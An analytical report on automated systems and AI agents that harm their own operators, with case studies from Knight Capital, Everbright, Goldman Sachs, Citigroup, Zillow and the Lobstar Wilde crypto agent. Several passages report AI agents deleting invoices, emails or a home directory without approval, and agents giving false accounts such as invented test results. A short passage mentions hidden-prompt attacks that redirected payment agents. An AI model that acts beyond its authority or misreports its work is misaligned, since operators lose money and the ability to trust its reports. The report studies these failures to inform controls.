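# When autonomous agents harm their own operators: financial and operational incidents without human approval

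## What a self-inflicted agent incident is

A self-inflicted agent incident occurs when software that can act without asking for approval harms the person or organisation that deployed it, without an attacker causing the harm. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes one at a financial-services firm. The firm's AI system was reconciling the accounting ledger when it encountered a corrupted entry and made more than 15,000 paid calls to other software in under an hour. The cloud bill came to about $50,000, and Churchill stresses that nobody had hacked anything. He traces the case to *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from Mandiant, Google's security firm.

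An *agent* is software that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal. An *AI agent* is one driven by a language model. The *principal* is the person or organisation that deploys the agent, gives it access and is accountable for what it does. Papers also call the principal the "owner", "operator" or "deployer". *Execution rights* are the permissions and credentials an agent needs to carry out an action rather than only propose it, such as the key to a brokerage account or the right to delete files on a server.

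*Human approval*, or sign-off, is a person's consent to a specific action before it takes effect. A principal who gives a trading program the key to a brokerage account has authorised a class of orders without approving any specific one. The distinction matters most when an action differs from its description. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) cites a coding agent that got a folder path wrong and ran a command that deletes everything in the user's home directory. Someone who had agreed to a "clean-up" would not have agreed to that command, and the paper's remedy is approval for the exact command. That approval would still cover only the command line, not each email or file that the command then removes.

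### Fixed rules and self-chosen steps

Some agents follow rules that a programmer wrote out in full beforehand, such as a trading program that sells a share when its price falls below 40. The order router behind the 2012 losses at the US broker Knight Capital was software of this older kind. An AI agent instead gets a goal in ordinary language, such as "clear the backlog of supplier invoices", and works out along the way which files to open, which tools to call and what to do when a tool fails.

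An engineer can read the trading rule, list the conditions that trigger it and test each one in advance. This is not possible for an AI agent working through the backlog, because the model generates its steps only as it works. When a fixed rule receives data its programmer did not foresee, it usually crashes or repeats the same mistake. An AI agent may instead improvise a way around the problem, which can do more harm than the problem itself.

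The principal's position is much the same in both cases, though. It has handed over execution rights, does not see each action beforehand, and bears the losses. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers only AI systems, but its definition of autonomy is useful for comparing the two. It defines autonomy as the amount of work a system completes between points of human involvement, which are set by whoever deploys the system. By that measure, a simple trading program that sends a thousand orders between human checks has more autonomy than a sophisticated coding assistant that waits for approval after every edit. Wang and colleagues do note that research on fixed-function automation dealt with trained operators, while the users of AI agents are often ordinary people delegating open-ended tasks. Principals in the AI cases therefore tend to know less about what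 to watch for.

### Owner-harm, and what the definition lets in

Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Owner-Harm*, give what they present as the first formal definition of the harm an agent does to its own deployer. Their owner, O, has a utility function U_O, which assigns to every state of the world a number for how well the owner fares in it. The agent takes a sequence of actions **a** = (a₁, …, aₙ), which turns a starting state s₀ into a later state s′. The sequence causes owner-harm if and only if

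U_O(s′) < U_O(s₀) ∧ ∃ aᵢ ∈ **a** : cause(aᵢ, s₀ → s′)

In words, the owner is worse off after the actions than before, and at least one of the actions helped cause the change. The cause may be proximate (the step that directly produced the loss) or distal (an earlier step that led to it). Zhang and Jiang model the agent as a language model with tools, but the formula doesn't refer to the language model, so it applies equally well to a fixed-rule program.

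They then distinguish two forms of owner-harm. It is *direct* when the agent is the proximate cause, and *indirect* when an adversary manipulates the agent's policy (whatever determines which action it picks) so that it produces the harmful sequence. The standard example of such manipulation is *prompt injection*, which is text that an outsider plants and that an AI agent treats as an instruction. As written, the forms overlap, since an agent that wires money to a thief because of a planted sentence is arguably still the proximate cause of the payment. Other harms fit neither form. If an agent enters a wrong stock count and a manager relies on it to order goods a month later, the agent was a distal cause and nobody manipulated it.

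Suppose a small firm has €60,000 in the bank and owes a supplier €1,840. A simple measure of its utility is cash minus unpaid bills, which gives €58,160. The firm's payment agent misplaces the decimal point and sends €18,400. The firm now has €41,600 and owes nothing, so its utility has dropped by €16,560. Because the payment caused the drop, it meets the definition of direct owner-harm. If the agent had sent the correct sum, cash and debt would have fallen by the same amount and utility would not have changed.

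Suppose a fund tells a trading program to buy 1,000 shares at €50, and the price then falls to €48. The fund has lost €2,000, and because the purchase was a cause of the loss, this case also meets the definition. Yet the program did exactly what the fund wanted, and the fund knowingly took the risk. If this counts as owner-harm, so does every losing trade, and the term cannot distinguish malfunctions from ordinary trading losses.

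The formula has no term for permission. Zhang and Jiang define an "authorization scope", the set of actions the owner has explicitly sanctioned without further confirmation, and one of their eight categories of harm, "unauthorized autonomy", depends on it. But they use the scope to explain why generic safety filters miss owner-harm, and leave it out of the definition. A self-inflicted incident therefore needs a further condition: the action that caused the loss departed from what the principal had authorised or would have approved.

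Authorisation alone is not enough to define these incidents. PwC's *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* describes a company in which a chain of agents responded to each closed sale by booking revenue, buying outside services and raising sales commissions. Each action was individually authorised, but nobody reviewed their combined financial effect, and in 87 cases the commission exceeded what the deal earned after outside costs. A sales director would be very unlikely to approve that, so the condition has to apply to a run of actions taken together as well as to each action in it.

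Hindsight can distort judgments about what a principal "would have approved". After the price has fallen, the fund will wish it had never bought the shares. The test is whether the principal would have said yes just before the action, given the order and an accurate description of it. The answer is yes for the shares and no for the €18,400, but real cases can be much less clear. A written limit that predates the event is good evidence of what the principal wanted. An angry post from the day after is weaker evidence, because the writer already knows the outcome.

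The formula's baseline is also a problem. Suppose the payment agent collects €30,000 in overdue customer debts in the morning and overpays the supplier in the afternoon. By evening the firm is €13,440 up, so by the formula no owner-harm occurred over the day. Judging each payment separately would fix this, but it would make PwC's commissions harder to catch, because the problem there was the combination. It seems better to measure the loss against the state that the authorised actions would have produced. On that measure the firm is €16,560 short, whatever else the agent did that day.

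Conversely, an unauthorised trade that happens to make money is a near miss rather than an incident, because the agent exceeded its authority but the principal lost nothing. It still shows that the agent was able to trade without authorisation.

### From input to reversal

Six links connect the data an agent receives to the loss its principal bears. An error can enter at one link and be stopped at a later one, so it is useful to ask in any case where the error began and why no later link stopped it.

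| Link | What happens there | In the invented payment |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The agent takes in data and instructions | It reads €1,840 as €18,400 |
| Decision | It selects an action | Pay the invoice now |
| Authority | Its execution rights permit the action, or a person has to approve it | The firm has set no limit on single payments |
| Execution | The action takes effect | The bank sends the money |
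| Detection | A person or a monitoring system notices | A bookkeeper sees the balance on Friday |
| Reversal | The principal undoes the action, wholly or in part | The supplier returns the excess, or refuses |

It is easy to confuse whether an agent's decision was sound with whether the agent should have had the authority to act on it. In Accounting Today's *Rogue agents*, Aaron Harris, chief technology officer of the accounting-software company Sage, describes an experiment in which an AI agent kept the books of a fictional company. When two invoices for the same amount arrived from the same vendor on the same day, the agent deleted one as a duplicate without asking. Harris thought the agent's suspicion was reasonable but the deletion was wrong. Making the agent better at spotting duplicates would not fix the fault, which was that it could delete an invoice without approval.

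*Bad input* is a failure at the input link, where data are wrong, missing or misread and the agent acts on them as if they were sound. The misplaced decimal point and the corrupted ledger entry are both examples. A *rule misfire* is a failure at the decision link, where a rule or instruction runs when it should not, or does something other than what its author intended. "Pay every invoice on arrival" misfires when a supplier sends the same invoice twice, even though the agent has read both copies correctly.

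In a fixed-rule program, the rules are in the code and the data come from outside, so the two are clearly separate. An AI agent receives much of both as text in one stream, so a rule can be lost like any other piece of data. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* includes the case of a user whose agent deleted emails without her approval. She blamed the deletion on the agent's summary of its conversation history, which had left out her instruction to wait for approval.

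Even a small error of either sort can do serious damage. For an action that repeats, the loss is roughly the cost of one action, times the number of actions per minute, times the minutes until someone stops it, minus whatever the principal recovers. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026), a catalogue of AI agents that overran their budgets, describes the typical case, in which a failed step costs a few cents, the agent retries it, nothing caps the running total, and the deployer loses thousands of dollars before anyone looks. At 4 cents an attempt and ten attempts a second, the loss is $24 a minute, or $1,440 an hour. A clerk making the same mistake once a minute would lose $2.40 an hour and would probably stop sooner.

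The time until someone notices often matters most. Spending controls can reveal a problem too late. InfoQ (2026), discussing agents with cloud credentials, notes that budget-based controls work when the invoice arrives, whereas alerts on individual requests work at the time of the action. The principal cannot rely on the agent to report the problem either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 207 incidents and exploits in which agents damaged or leaked files. Among the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% and gave a false account, such as invented test results, in another 11%.

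How much of the loss is permanent depends on whether the operator can reverse the agent's actions. In the same collection, 40% of the cases with a known outcome were unrecoverable, with total loss of the data in 23% and partial loss in 17%. The true share is probably lower, since people have more reason to report a file they lost for good than one they restored in a minute. With payments, a bank can sometimes recall a transfer, but *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) warns that the irreversibility of blockchain transactions amplifies the consequences of an AI failure. Irreversible actions are most harmful when the agent also acts quickly. A firm that can undo a thousand wrong payments loses mainly a week of somebody's time, and a firm whose agent makes one irreversible payment a month has time to look at each. If the agent makes irreversible payments by the hundred, the firm can neither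 undo them nor check each one.

### Attacks and harm to outsiders

Self-inflicted incidents exclude attacks, even when the principal bears the loss. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) records campaigns in which instructions hidden in malicious websites led AI agents to send money, and *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) has a separate code, "agent goal hijack", for cases in which an attacker's content redirects an agent. Attackers adapt to new defences, unlike accidental errors such as a misplaced decimal point, so protection that works against one may do little against the other. Self-inflicted incidents also exclude harm that falls only on outsiders. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that overwhelms another company's service with requests, when that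 company has no way to tell whose agent sent them. The paper classifies cases by the operator's intent, so it counts prompt injection against an honest operator as unintentional harm; whether an incident is self-inflicted depends instead on whether an attacker caused the loss. Real cases can mix all of these. The overwhelmed company may identify the principal and bill it, and the missing payment limit that allowed a mistaken €18,400 payment to a supplier would also have allowed a payment of that size to a thief.

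## Official investigations of automated trading losses

The best-documented cases of automated systems harming their own operators come from securities trading. Brokers let software execute trades long before AI agents existed, and when that software disturbs a market badly enough, a regulator can demand the firm's logs, emails and records of code changes. The trading programs in these cases all followed fixed rules, so investigators could usually identify the function or setting at fault.

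### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares in 2011 and 2012. On the morning of 1 August 2012, its order router bought and sold hundreds of millions of shares that nobody had asked for, and the firm lost more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) details the findings of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigation. Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. When it announced the settlement, the SEC (2013) called it the first case under its market access rule, which requires brokers that connect directly to exchanges to control the risks of doing so.

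The router, called SMARS, split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent these to exchanges and other trading venues. For a customer who wanted 5,000 shares, it might send ten child orders of 500 and then stop. On 1 August, part of the router kept sending child orders when it should have stopped.

The fault lay in Power Peg, a function that had generated some of the router's child orders until Knight stopped using it in 2003. Knight left it on the servers, where other software could still call it. While Power Peg was in use, a counter added up the shares traded for each parent order and stopped the function once the order was full. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to an earlier point in the router's sequence of steps and did not retest Power Peg. The function would no longer stop when an order was full, but this did no harm as long as nothing called it.

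In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for the Retail Liquidity Program, a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders that was due to start on 1 August. Knight intended the new code to replace an old function, Power Peg, and reused that function's flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order that selects the code to handle it. An order marked "yes" would run the new code on servers that had it, but would still run Power Peg on any server that didn't.

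Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July. The router ran on eight servers, and a technician failed to copy the code to one of them, so the same flag had a different meaning on that server than on the other seven. No second technician reviewed the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a review.

The first warning came at about 8:01 a.m., when an internal system began sending automatic emails in response to customer orders for the early session. The emails named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". By the time the market opened at 9:30, the system had sent 97 of them to a group of Knight staff. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff did not generally read them when they came in. The SEC considers them a missed chance to find the fault before trading began. That seems fair, although anyone who opened one would have needed to know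 what Power Peg was, and the firm had stopped using it nine years earlier.

When the market opened, the seven updated servers handled their orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which sent child orders in rapid succession for every parent order it received, regardless of how many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's systems recorded that the customers' orders had been filled but did not send this information to the router.

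In 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering 397 million shares. That is about 1,500 trades a second and nearly 19,000 for each customer order. The SEC reported more than 4 million orders in its press release, but in its formal findings it reported "millions" of orders and over 4 million executions, or completed trades.

Knight now owned about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies that it had not meant to buy. In the other 74, it had a short position of about $3.15 billion, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them back. If prices had not moved, it could have unwound both positions for little more than the cost of trading. But Knight's own orders had pushed up the prices of the shares it bought and pushed down the prices of those it sold. In 75 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than a fifth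 of all trading during the incident, and its trades contributed to price moves of more than 5%. In 37 of those, it accounted for more than half the trading, and the price moved by more than 10%. Its eventual loss was about 7% of the two positions combined.

Knight's technology team looked for the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. This was a reasonable guess, since the trouble had started on the code's first day of use. But only the new code had kept those servers from running Power Peg, so removing it made the problem worse as further customer orders activated Power Peg there too. Knight had no mechanism to halt the router automatically when its output became abnormal, and no procedure telling staff when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. A *kill switch*, which halts an agent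 or cancels its pending actions at once, is of little use if staff don't know when to use it.

### Why Knight's controls did not stop the orders

Knight did have controls, several of them aimed at exactly this kind of event.

| Control | What it did | Why the orders got through |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on incoming orders | Screened orders for errors before they reached the router | The customers' orders were sound, and the error arose inside the router |
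| Price cap | Kept an order's limit price within 9.5% of the best quoted price | It did not apply to orders received before the open for the opening auction, which included the 212 |
| Account limit | Set a $2 million limit on the account that collected unmatched trades | No automatic control enforced the limit |
| Position monitor | Showed staff the firm's positions after each trade | It could not block an order and sent no alerts |

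The account in the third row, known as the 33 Account, temporarily held trades that Knight's systems could not match to an unfilled customer order. That morning, Knight built up positions more than 3,000 times the account's limit. From the market's opening, senior staff watched the positions grow on PMON, the position monitor. PMON did not display limits, so staff had to know the limit already to see that the account had exceeded it. PMON's reports also lagged and became inaccurate when volumes were high. Because the account held trades from several sources, staff could not quickly work out where these trades were coming from.

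The error entered at the decision link, one of the six links from input to reversal. The 212 orders were genuine and the router had read them correctly, so this was a rule misfire rather than bad input. Knight then relied on PMON, a detection tool, in place of a control at the authority link. Neither a hard limit nor a pre-trade control would have depended on someone reading a screen correctly. A *hard limit* is a cap that the surrounding system enforces whatever the agent decides, and a *pre-trade control* is an automatic check that can reject an order before it reaches the market. Knight had pre-trade controls, but none at the last point before orders left the router.

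Ten months earlier, bad input had cost Knight nearly $7.5 million. In October 2011 the firm ran a weekend disaster-recovery test using test data, and when trading began on Monday morning, one of its market-making desks was still generating price quotes from that data. Knight responded by limiting the system to market hours, making it stop quoting after a trade, and adding a check of the test data to a recovery checklist. It did not consider whether another system might send bad orders for another reason. The SEC criticized Knight for making only changes "designed to prevent the exact problem at hand from recurring".

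The firm's compliance reviews were similarly narrow. Before the market access rule took effect in July 2011, staff listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended. They did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Later reviews did not consider it either, partly because staff spent much of their time correcting an incomplete description of the firm's systems.

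The SEC identifies several simple measures that could have prevented Knight Capital's loss: a second person checking the installation, a retest of the Power Peg function in 2005, or a procedure for acting on the automated error emails. All are plausible, but they are much easier to identify once investigators know which server, function and emails mattered. The SEC also criticises Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. This criticism depends less on hindsight, because such a comparison would have shown 212 orders turning into millions even if nobody at Knight had anticipated the cause.

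### Everbright and Goldman Sachs, August 2013

A year later, two more brokers sent out floods of unintended orders within four days of each other.

The first was Everbright Securities, a large state-controlled Chinese broker. One of its desks used the firm's own money to trade exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and can themselves be bought and sold like a share. *光大乌龙指* ("Everbright's fat finger"), a commentary by Ouyang Liangyi, a finance scholar at Peking University, explains the strategy. A fund that tracks 180 Shanghai shares should cost about as much as the shares do. When it costs more, a trader can buy the shares, exchange them for units of the fund and sell the units at a profit. The gap can close in moments, so Everbright used a program to place the orders once a trader had decided to act.

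On 16 August the trader had a daily limit of 80 million yuan. The trader sent three batches of orders that morning, none worth more than 2 million yuan, according to the firm's report as retold in Zhang Qiang's teaching case *内部控制与风险管理缺陷及其防控对策* ("Defects in internal control and risk management, and how to prevent them"). Then, just after 11:05, the program generated 26,082 unexpected orders in two seconds.

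Ouyang traces the erroneous orders to a "re-order" button. The trader had asked a programmer how it worked, and the programmer pressed it to demonstrate. The button was supposed to place top-up orders for 24 stocks, but the code called the wrong function and ordered 24 complete baskets of the index's shares, at about 1 billion yuan each. The order-sending part of the system also failed to properly check the available funds for market orders (orders to trade at the going price), so the limit of 80 million yuan did not stop orders worth 23.4 billion.

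The China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) named the same two faults, "program call errors" and "quota control failure", in a statement quoted in WatersTechnology's *CSRC Widens Everbright Glitch Probe*. Chen (2013), in *Error costs Everbright millions*, reports that the CSRC also found that the desk had used the system for fewer than 15 trading days, that the firm had not tested it enough to find the flaws, and that the desk had never been part of the firm's internal risk-control system.

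The newspapers' label for this, a "fat finger" trade, is misleading because it usually means a typing mistake. The CSRC's initial inquiry identified no human error, according to a summary by the Chinese financial-market association NAFMII (2013). If Ouyang's account is right, someone pressed the correct button for what they wanted to show. The error was therefore a rule misfire at the decision link. The authority link also failed, because the software had a setting for the trader's limit but did not enforce it.

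Detection took about two minutes. According to the Shanghai Stock Exchange's *SSE Q&A on "Incident of Everbright Securities" on August 16*, the exchange's alarms went off after 11:05 and its staff were phoning the firm by 11:07. The trader noticed the problem at about the same time, cancelled the unfilled orders and shut the program down. By then Everbright had bought 7.27 billion yuan of shares, and the Shanghai Composite Index had jumped 5.96%.

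Everbright applied to have the trades cancelled, as South China Morning Post's *Everbright 'fat finger' error sparks mad rally in Shanghai* reported, but the exchange refused. It said that every order had complied with its rules on price and size, and that Chinese law protects the results of trades made under the rules. Cancelling the trades would also have hurt investors who had sold at the high prices.

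Everbright also could not resell the shares that day, because China's "T+1" system makes buyers wait until the next trading day (Beijing Review, 2013). The firm tried to protect itself by shorting index futures, a position that gains when the market falls, and by converting some of the shares into fund units that it could sell at once. The trader began hedging on a small scale that morning, following the desk's written rule to hedge after a system fault. Executives agreed on a much larger round over lunch, and the desk began carrying it out before the firm disclosed the incident to the market at about 14:20. The CSRC ruled that these afternoon trades were insider trading.

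CNNMoney's *China Everbright fined for insider trading* (2013) reports that the CSRC confiscated the 87.2 million yuan profit from the hedging and imposed a fine of five times that amount, for a total penalty of 523 million yuan. The regulator also banned four former executives from the securities industry for life, according to China Daily's *Regulator sets final penalties for trading error by Everbright* (2013).

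Everbright's loss on the mistaken purchases themselves is harder to establish. Shi (2013), in *Everbright releases report on trading error*, cites a company filing that put the loss from the case at 523 million yuan. Finextra's *China extends probe into brokerage IT after Everbright reports $85.5 million loss* treats that loss as additional to the penalty. But the two amounts are identical, so the loss in the filing was probably the penalty itself. Ouyang roughly estimated that, at that day's closing prices, the purchases and hedges together might have gained the firm more than 50 million yuan.

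The incident cost the firm money in other ways. China Daily (2014) reports that the firm's total profit for 2013 fell by 62.89%, and that the company blamed a slump in investment profits on assets it had sold because of the incident. Outside investors also lost money. The index finished the day down 0.64%, and small investors who bought near the top lost more than 4%, according to Ouyang.

Goldman Sachs's error on 20 August, like Knight's, followed a software change. According to the SEC (2015), the bank had introduced a function that matched its own options orders with those of clients. *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule*, a post on the law blog SEC Actions, explains that the bank's orders were conditional offers meant to stay inside the matching system until a suitable client order arrived. A configuration error turned these offers into live orders priced at $1. Goldman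 sent about 16,000 of them to the options exchanges in less than an hour, before regular trading began.

Goldman's price check allowed a far wider range of prices before the open than during regular hours. The SEC found that the regular settings would have intercepted thousands of the $1 orders. The bank also had circuit breakers, which shut off outgoing order messages when they exceeded a certain rate. These worked, but an employee then lifted them by hand. *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015), a Reuters report in The Star, gives the SEC's explanation that the employee believed he had the authority and no one objected. According to SEC Actions, staff lifted the blocks repeatedly before the open and for two minutes after it.

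Goldman's employee removed a protection that was working, which complicates the idea that a person in the loop makes an agent safer. He approved letting messages flow again, presumably without knowing what was in them, but did not approve 16,000 option orders at $1. The bank had not properly circulated its policy on when staff could lift the blocks, and the employees responsible did not fully understand it.

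Within minutes of the open, traders had bought and sold about 1.5 million contracts, representing 150 million shares, against Goldman's orders. The bank could have lost $500 million, but it lost about $38 million because the exchanges cancelled or repriced many of the trades under their rules on "clearly erroneous" transactions. Goldman paid a $7 million penalty, again without admitting or denying the findings.

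The Shanghai exchange discussed the Goldman case when it defended its decision not to cancel Everbright's trades, and its explanation helps explain why exchanges reverse some mistaken trades and not others. A wrong price is easier to recognise than a wrong quantity, because it can be compared with the market price, whereas an unusually large order may come from a big investor in a hurry. Everbright's orders were at market prices and within the size limits, so they looked deliberate from the outside. The US exchanges also already had standards for cancelling trades. Shanghai had no precedent, and would have had to decide which trades to cancel, and from what time, after seeing who would gain.

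Exchanges do not always cancel trades made at obviously wrong prices. In December 2013 HanMag Securities, a small South Korean broker, entered a wrong value in a setting its program used to price options. The program then traded at prices far from the market for a couple of minutes. The exchange did not cancel the trades, and HanMag lost about 46 billion won (more than $40 million) and later went bankrupt. This was a simple case of bad input, because the program applied its formula correctly to the wrong value. No later check tested whether the resulting prices made sense.

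### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Citigroup's case also began with a person's input error. A trader at its London-based trading arm wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but, according to the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), mistakenly created one worth $444 billion, more than 7,600 times the intended value. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The remaining $189 billion went to an execution algorithm, a program that sells a large order in portions over the day.

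The Bank of England's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited* describes how the system displayed the order's 711 alerts to the trader in a single pop-up window. Sixty-five were "hard blocks", which a trader could not override, and the rest were "soft blocks", which a trader could. The window showed only the first 18 lines unless the trader scrolled down. The trader overrode all the soft blocks without reviewing them, which the system allowed. The system had no hard block on the total value of an order, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, concluded that one would have stopped the whole basket.

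Of these cases, this one comes closest to human approval as defined earlier, because a person saw a warning about a specific order and let it proceed. But the trader had already made the mistake, presumably without realising it, and believed the sale was worth $58 million. A line giving the total as $444 billion might have corrected that belief. The trader instead received more than 700 alerts in a box that fits 18, which were more likely to look like a nuisance to click away.

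The algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares on European exchanges before the trader cancelled the order, and cancelling did not reverse those sales. The total was about 24 times what the trader had meant to sell, but less than 1% of the order the algorithm had received. It stayed that low partly because the algorithm was designed to spread sales over the day, so the trader had time to notice the error. Nobody had that time with Knight's router, which made 1,500 trades a second.

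The two regulators fined the firm £61.6 million in total. Financial Institutions News' *FCA and PRA fine £60m for failures in trading systems and controls* (2024) dates the failings from April 2018 to May 2022, so the weaknesses had existed for about four years before this order exposed them. 11KBW (2024), a barristers' chambers with a member who advised the PRA, describes the case as the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules.

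### A slow loss: Zillow Offers

Speed made most of these losses worse, but automated decisions can cause equally large losses in a market as slow as housing. Zillow, a US property website, bought, repaired and resold homes through a programme called Zillow Offers, relying on a pricing model to decide what to pay. In 2021 it began using its published computer estimate as an initial cash offer for some homes, though it still had a home evaluated before making a final offer. In November 2021 Zillow announced it would close the programme. Its third-quarter accounts included a write-down of about $304 million because it had paid more for homes than it now expected to sell them for.

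In principle, a person had plenty of time to question any one purchase, but this did not help much, probably because the mistake was hard to see in a single house. An offer 5% too high looks like an ordinary offer, and it takes hundreds of resales to show that the forecast was off. It is also unclear how much the model was to blame. Investors who sued Zillow alleged that managers had raised offers above the model's figures to win more sellers.

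Zillow's losses may not count as a self-inflicted incident. Its executives knew they were betting on house prices, and they would most likely have approved the purchases with the information they had at the time. The case is therefore closer to that of a fund that bought shares before they fell than to that of a firm that overpaid its supplier because of a misplaced decimal point.

### How much weight the findings can bear

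Official investigators can obtain records that a firm would be unlikely to publish. Without the SEC's inquiry, outsiders would probably not know that Knight had moved a counter in 2005 or failed to act on 97 emails. Firms' first explanations are less reliable. Two days after Everbright's error, according to Beijing Review, its president said that the system had failed to receive its usual feedback on an 80-million-yuan order and had kept repeating it. That contradicts both the firm's own report, which puts each of the morning's batches at no more than 2 million yuan, and Ouyang's account of the "re-order" button. Evidence may also be altered before investigators examine it. Zhang relates that CSRC investigators found that Everbright's programmers had changed the trading software during the night after the incident, possibly to shift the blame to the company that had supplied part of it.

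The findings were also partly negotiated, and no trial tested them. Knight and Goldman settled without admitting anything. Citigroup did not dispute the regulators' findings and received a 30% reduction in each fine for settling, as the law firm Foot Anstey notes in *Enforcement Watch*. The counts of orders, shares and dollars are probably accurate, because they can be checked against exchange records. The judgments about what "could have" prevented a loss are less certain. They come from investigators who had to establish whether a firm had broken a rule about controls, and who would therefore tend to find missing controls.

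Investigations are a poor guide to how often such errors happen, because regulators usually investigate only after a market has been disturbed. The SEC mentioned Knight's $7.5 million loss in 2011 only as background in its order on the firm's far larger loss. At Goldman, the SEC found a weakness that had played no part in the incident. The bank calculated its use of capital only every 30 minutes, had no automatic way to stop orders that exceeded its capital threshold, and for several months left some business units out of the calculation. It is unknown how many other brokers had similar gaps but no incident. Figures from the Shanghai exchange give some hint of the scale. Its monitoring system was producing more than 100 alerts about abnormal trading a day, and staff referred nearly 1,000 a year for further investigation. Most of those were presumably not software errors, and the exchange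 gives no breakdown.

The cases also do not show how an AI agent would behave in the router's place, since an agent might have improvised, while Power Peg could only repeat the same action.

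## AI agents that lost or spent their owners' money

Most public information about AI agents' costly mistakes comes from owners, software vendors and journalists rather than from regulators, who can demand records. The sums are far smaller than the brokers' losses, and in the best-known case the amount the owner lost is unclear.

### Lobstar Wilde, 22 February 2026

Lobstar Wilde was an AI agent with a cryptocurrency wallet and an account on X. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, built it with OpenClaw, a framework for running personal AI agents, and gave it $50,000 of SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, Pash told the agent to turn this into $1 million and make no mistakes. Strangers soon created LOBSTAR, a memecoin (a token whose price depends on publicity), in the agent's honour and put 5% of the supply in its wallet.

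On 22 February an X user asked the agent for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat an uncle who had supposedly caught tetanus from a lobster. The agent had been answering such pleas with a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR. This time it sent everything it held, which *"Uncle was pinched by a lobster" tricked out of 440,000 dollars* (Chloe, 2026) puts at 52,439,283 tokens.

Pash explained the error under his username, pashpashpash, in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. An OpenClaw agent works from the text of its current conversation plus some files on disk. When the conversation gets too long, OpenClaw prompts the agent to save anything important to the files, then summarises the older messages. That morning Pash found the agent had stopped. A tool name in the conversation had exceeded a 200-character limit, so the model's provider was rejecting every request. Summarising also requires the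 model, so that failed too, and the agent never got the prompt to save its notes.

Pash had to start a new conversation. The files still described the agent's personality and tools, but the agent had never written down that it owned 52 million tokens. He told it to catch up by reading its old conversations, and it went back to giving tokens away. It bought about $300 of LOBSTAR for the man with the uncle, checked its balance only after the purchase, and mistook the whole balance for the tokens it had just bought.

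On this account, the error came from incomplete input. The balance was correct, but the agent didn't know how many tokens it had held before the purchase, which it could have learned by checking the balance beforehand. Comparing the balance with the price would also have exposed the mistake, since $300 bought roughly 36,000 tokens at the price SolanaFloor used, not 52 million.

Pash writes that knowledge of the tokens existed only in the crashed conversation, but also that the agent read transcripts of its old conversations while catching up. The agent may therefore have had access to the information and either not read that part or not used it.

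The agent also had too much authority, because nothing in the wallet limited the size of a transfer. This was partly deliberate. SolanaFloor reports that Pash advised developers to shape an agent's personality and motivations instead of telling it what not to do.

### Rival explanations of the transfer

Sikder (2026) reported in *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* that the agent had meant to send 52,439 tokens but sent 1,000 times as many. A possible reason, which Chloe credits to an X user called Branch, is that the agent misread the token's decimal places. The values fit this explanation reasonably well, since at the prices implied by press reports, 52,439 tokens were worth between $250 and $440, and 4 SOL was worth about $320.

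But the transfer also emptied the wallet, which would be a remarkable coincidence if the agent had only misplaced a decimal point. An agent that mistook its whole balance for what it had purchased would send exactly that amount. The figure of 52,439 may be the actual transfer divided by a thousand. Pash's explanation therefore seems much more likely, although he is its only source.

*AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation*, an OECD incident database entry labelled "AI generated", gives a third explanation, attributing the loss to a misread request. The agent posted afterwards that it had been trying to send $4, when the man had asked for 4 SOL, but confusing the two would have made the gift smaller than he requested.

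Chloe also treats the story about the uncle as social engineering, or manipulation through a false story. That might explain a gift of $300, but the man never asked for the other tokens. Pash initially suspected an attack but then ruled it out. AIXBT, another crypto agent, did lose funds to theft in March 2025. An intruder got into its control dashboard and queued commands that made it send away about 55 ether, then worth roughly $106,000.

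### What the tokens were worth

Estimates of the loss range from $250,000 to $450,000, but the recipient made only about $40,000.

| Amount | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About $250,000 | Market value at the time of the transfer | Sikder |
| About $440,000 | The same | Chloe, SolanaFloor |
| About $450,000 | The same | Pash |
| About $40,000 | What the recipient got by selling within about 15 minutes | SolanaFloor |
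| Almost $550,000 | Market value after the news had spread | SolanaFloor |

A market value is the number of tokens multiplied by the current price. LOBSTAR's price was changing quickly, so the estimates probably use prices from different moments. None of them allows for the effect of selling so many tokens at once.

That effect can be very large. Memecoins often trade against a pool that holds tokens on one side and money on the other. In a common design, the price adjusts to keep the product of the two amounts constant. Suppose a pool holds 1 million tokens and $10,000, so the price is one cent. If someone sells it 10 million tokens, worth $100,000 at that price, the pool ends up with 11 million tokens, and its money must fall to $10,000 ÷ 11, or about $909. The seller receives the other $9,091, about 9% of the tokens' market value. The man who received the LOBSTAR tokens also got about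 9% of the $441,000 that SolanaFloor reported.

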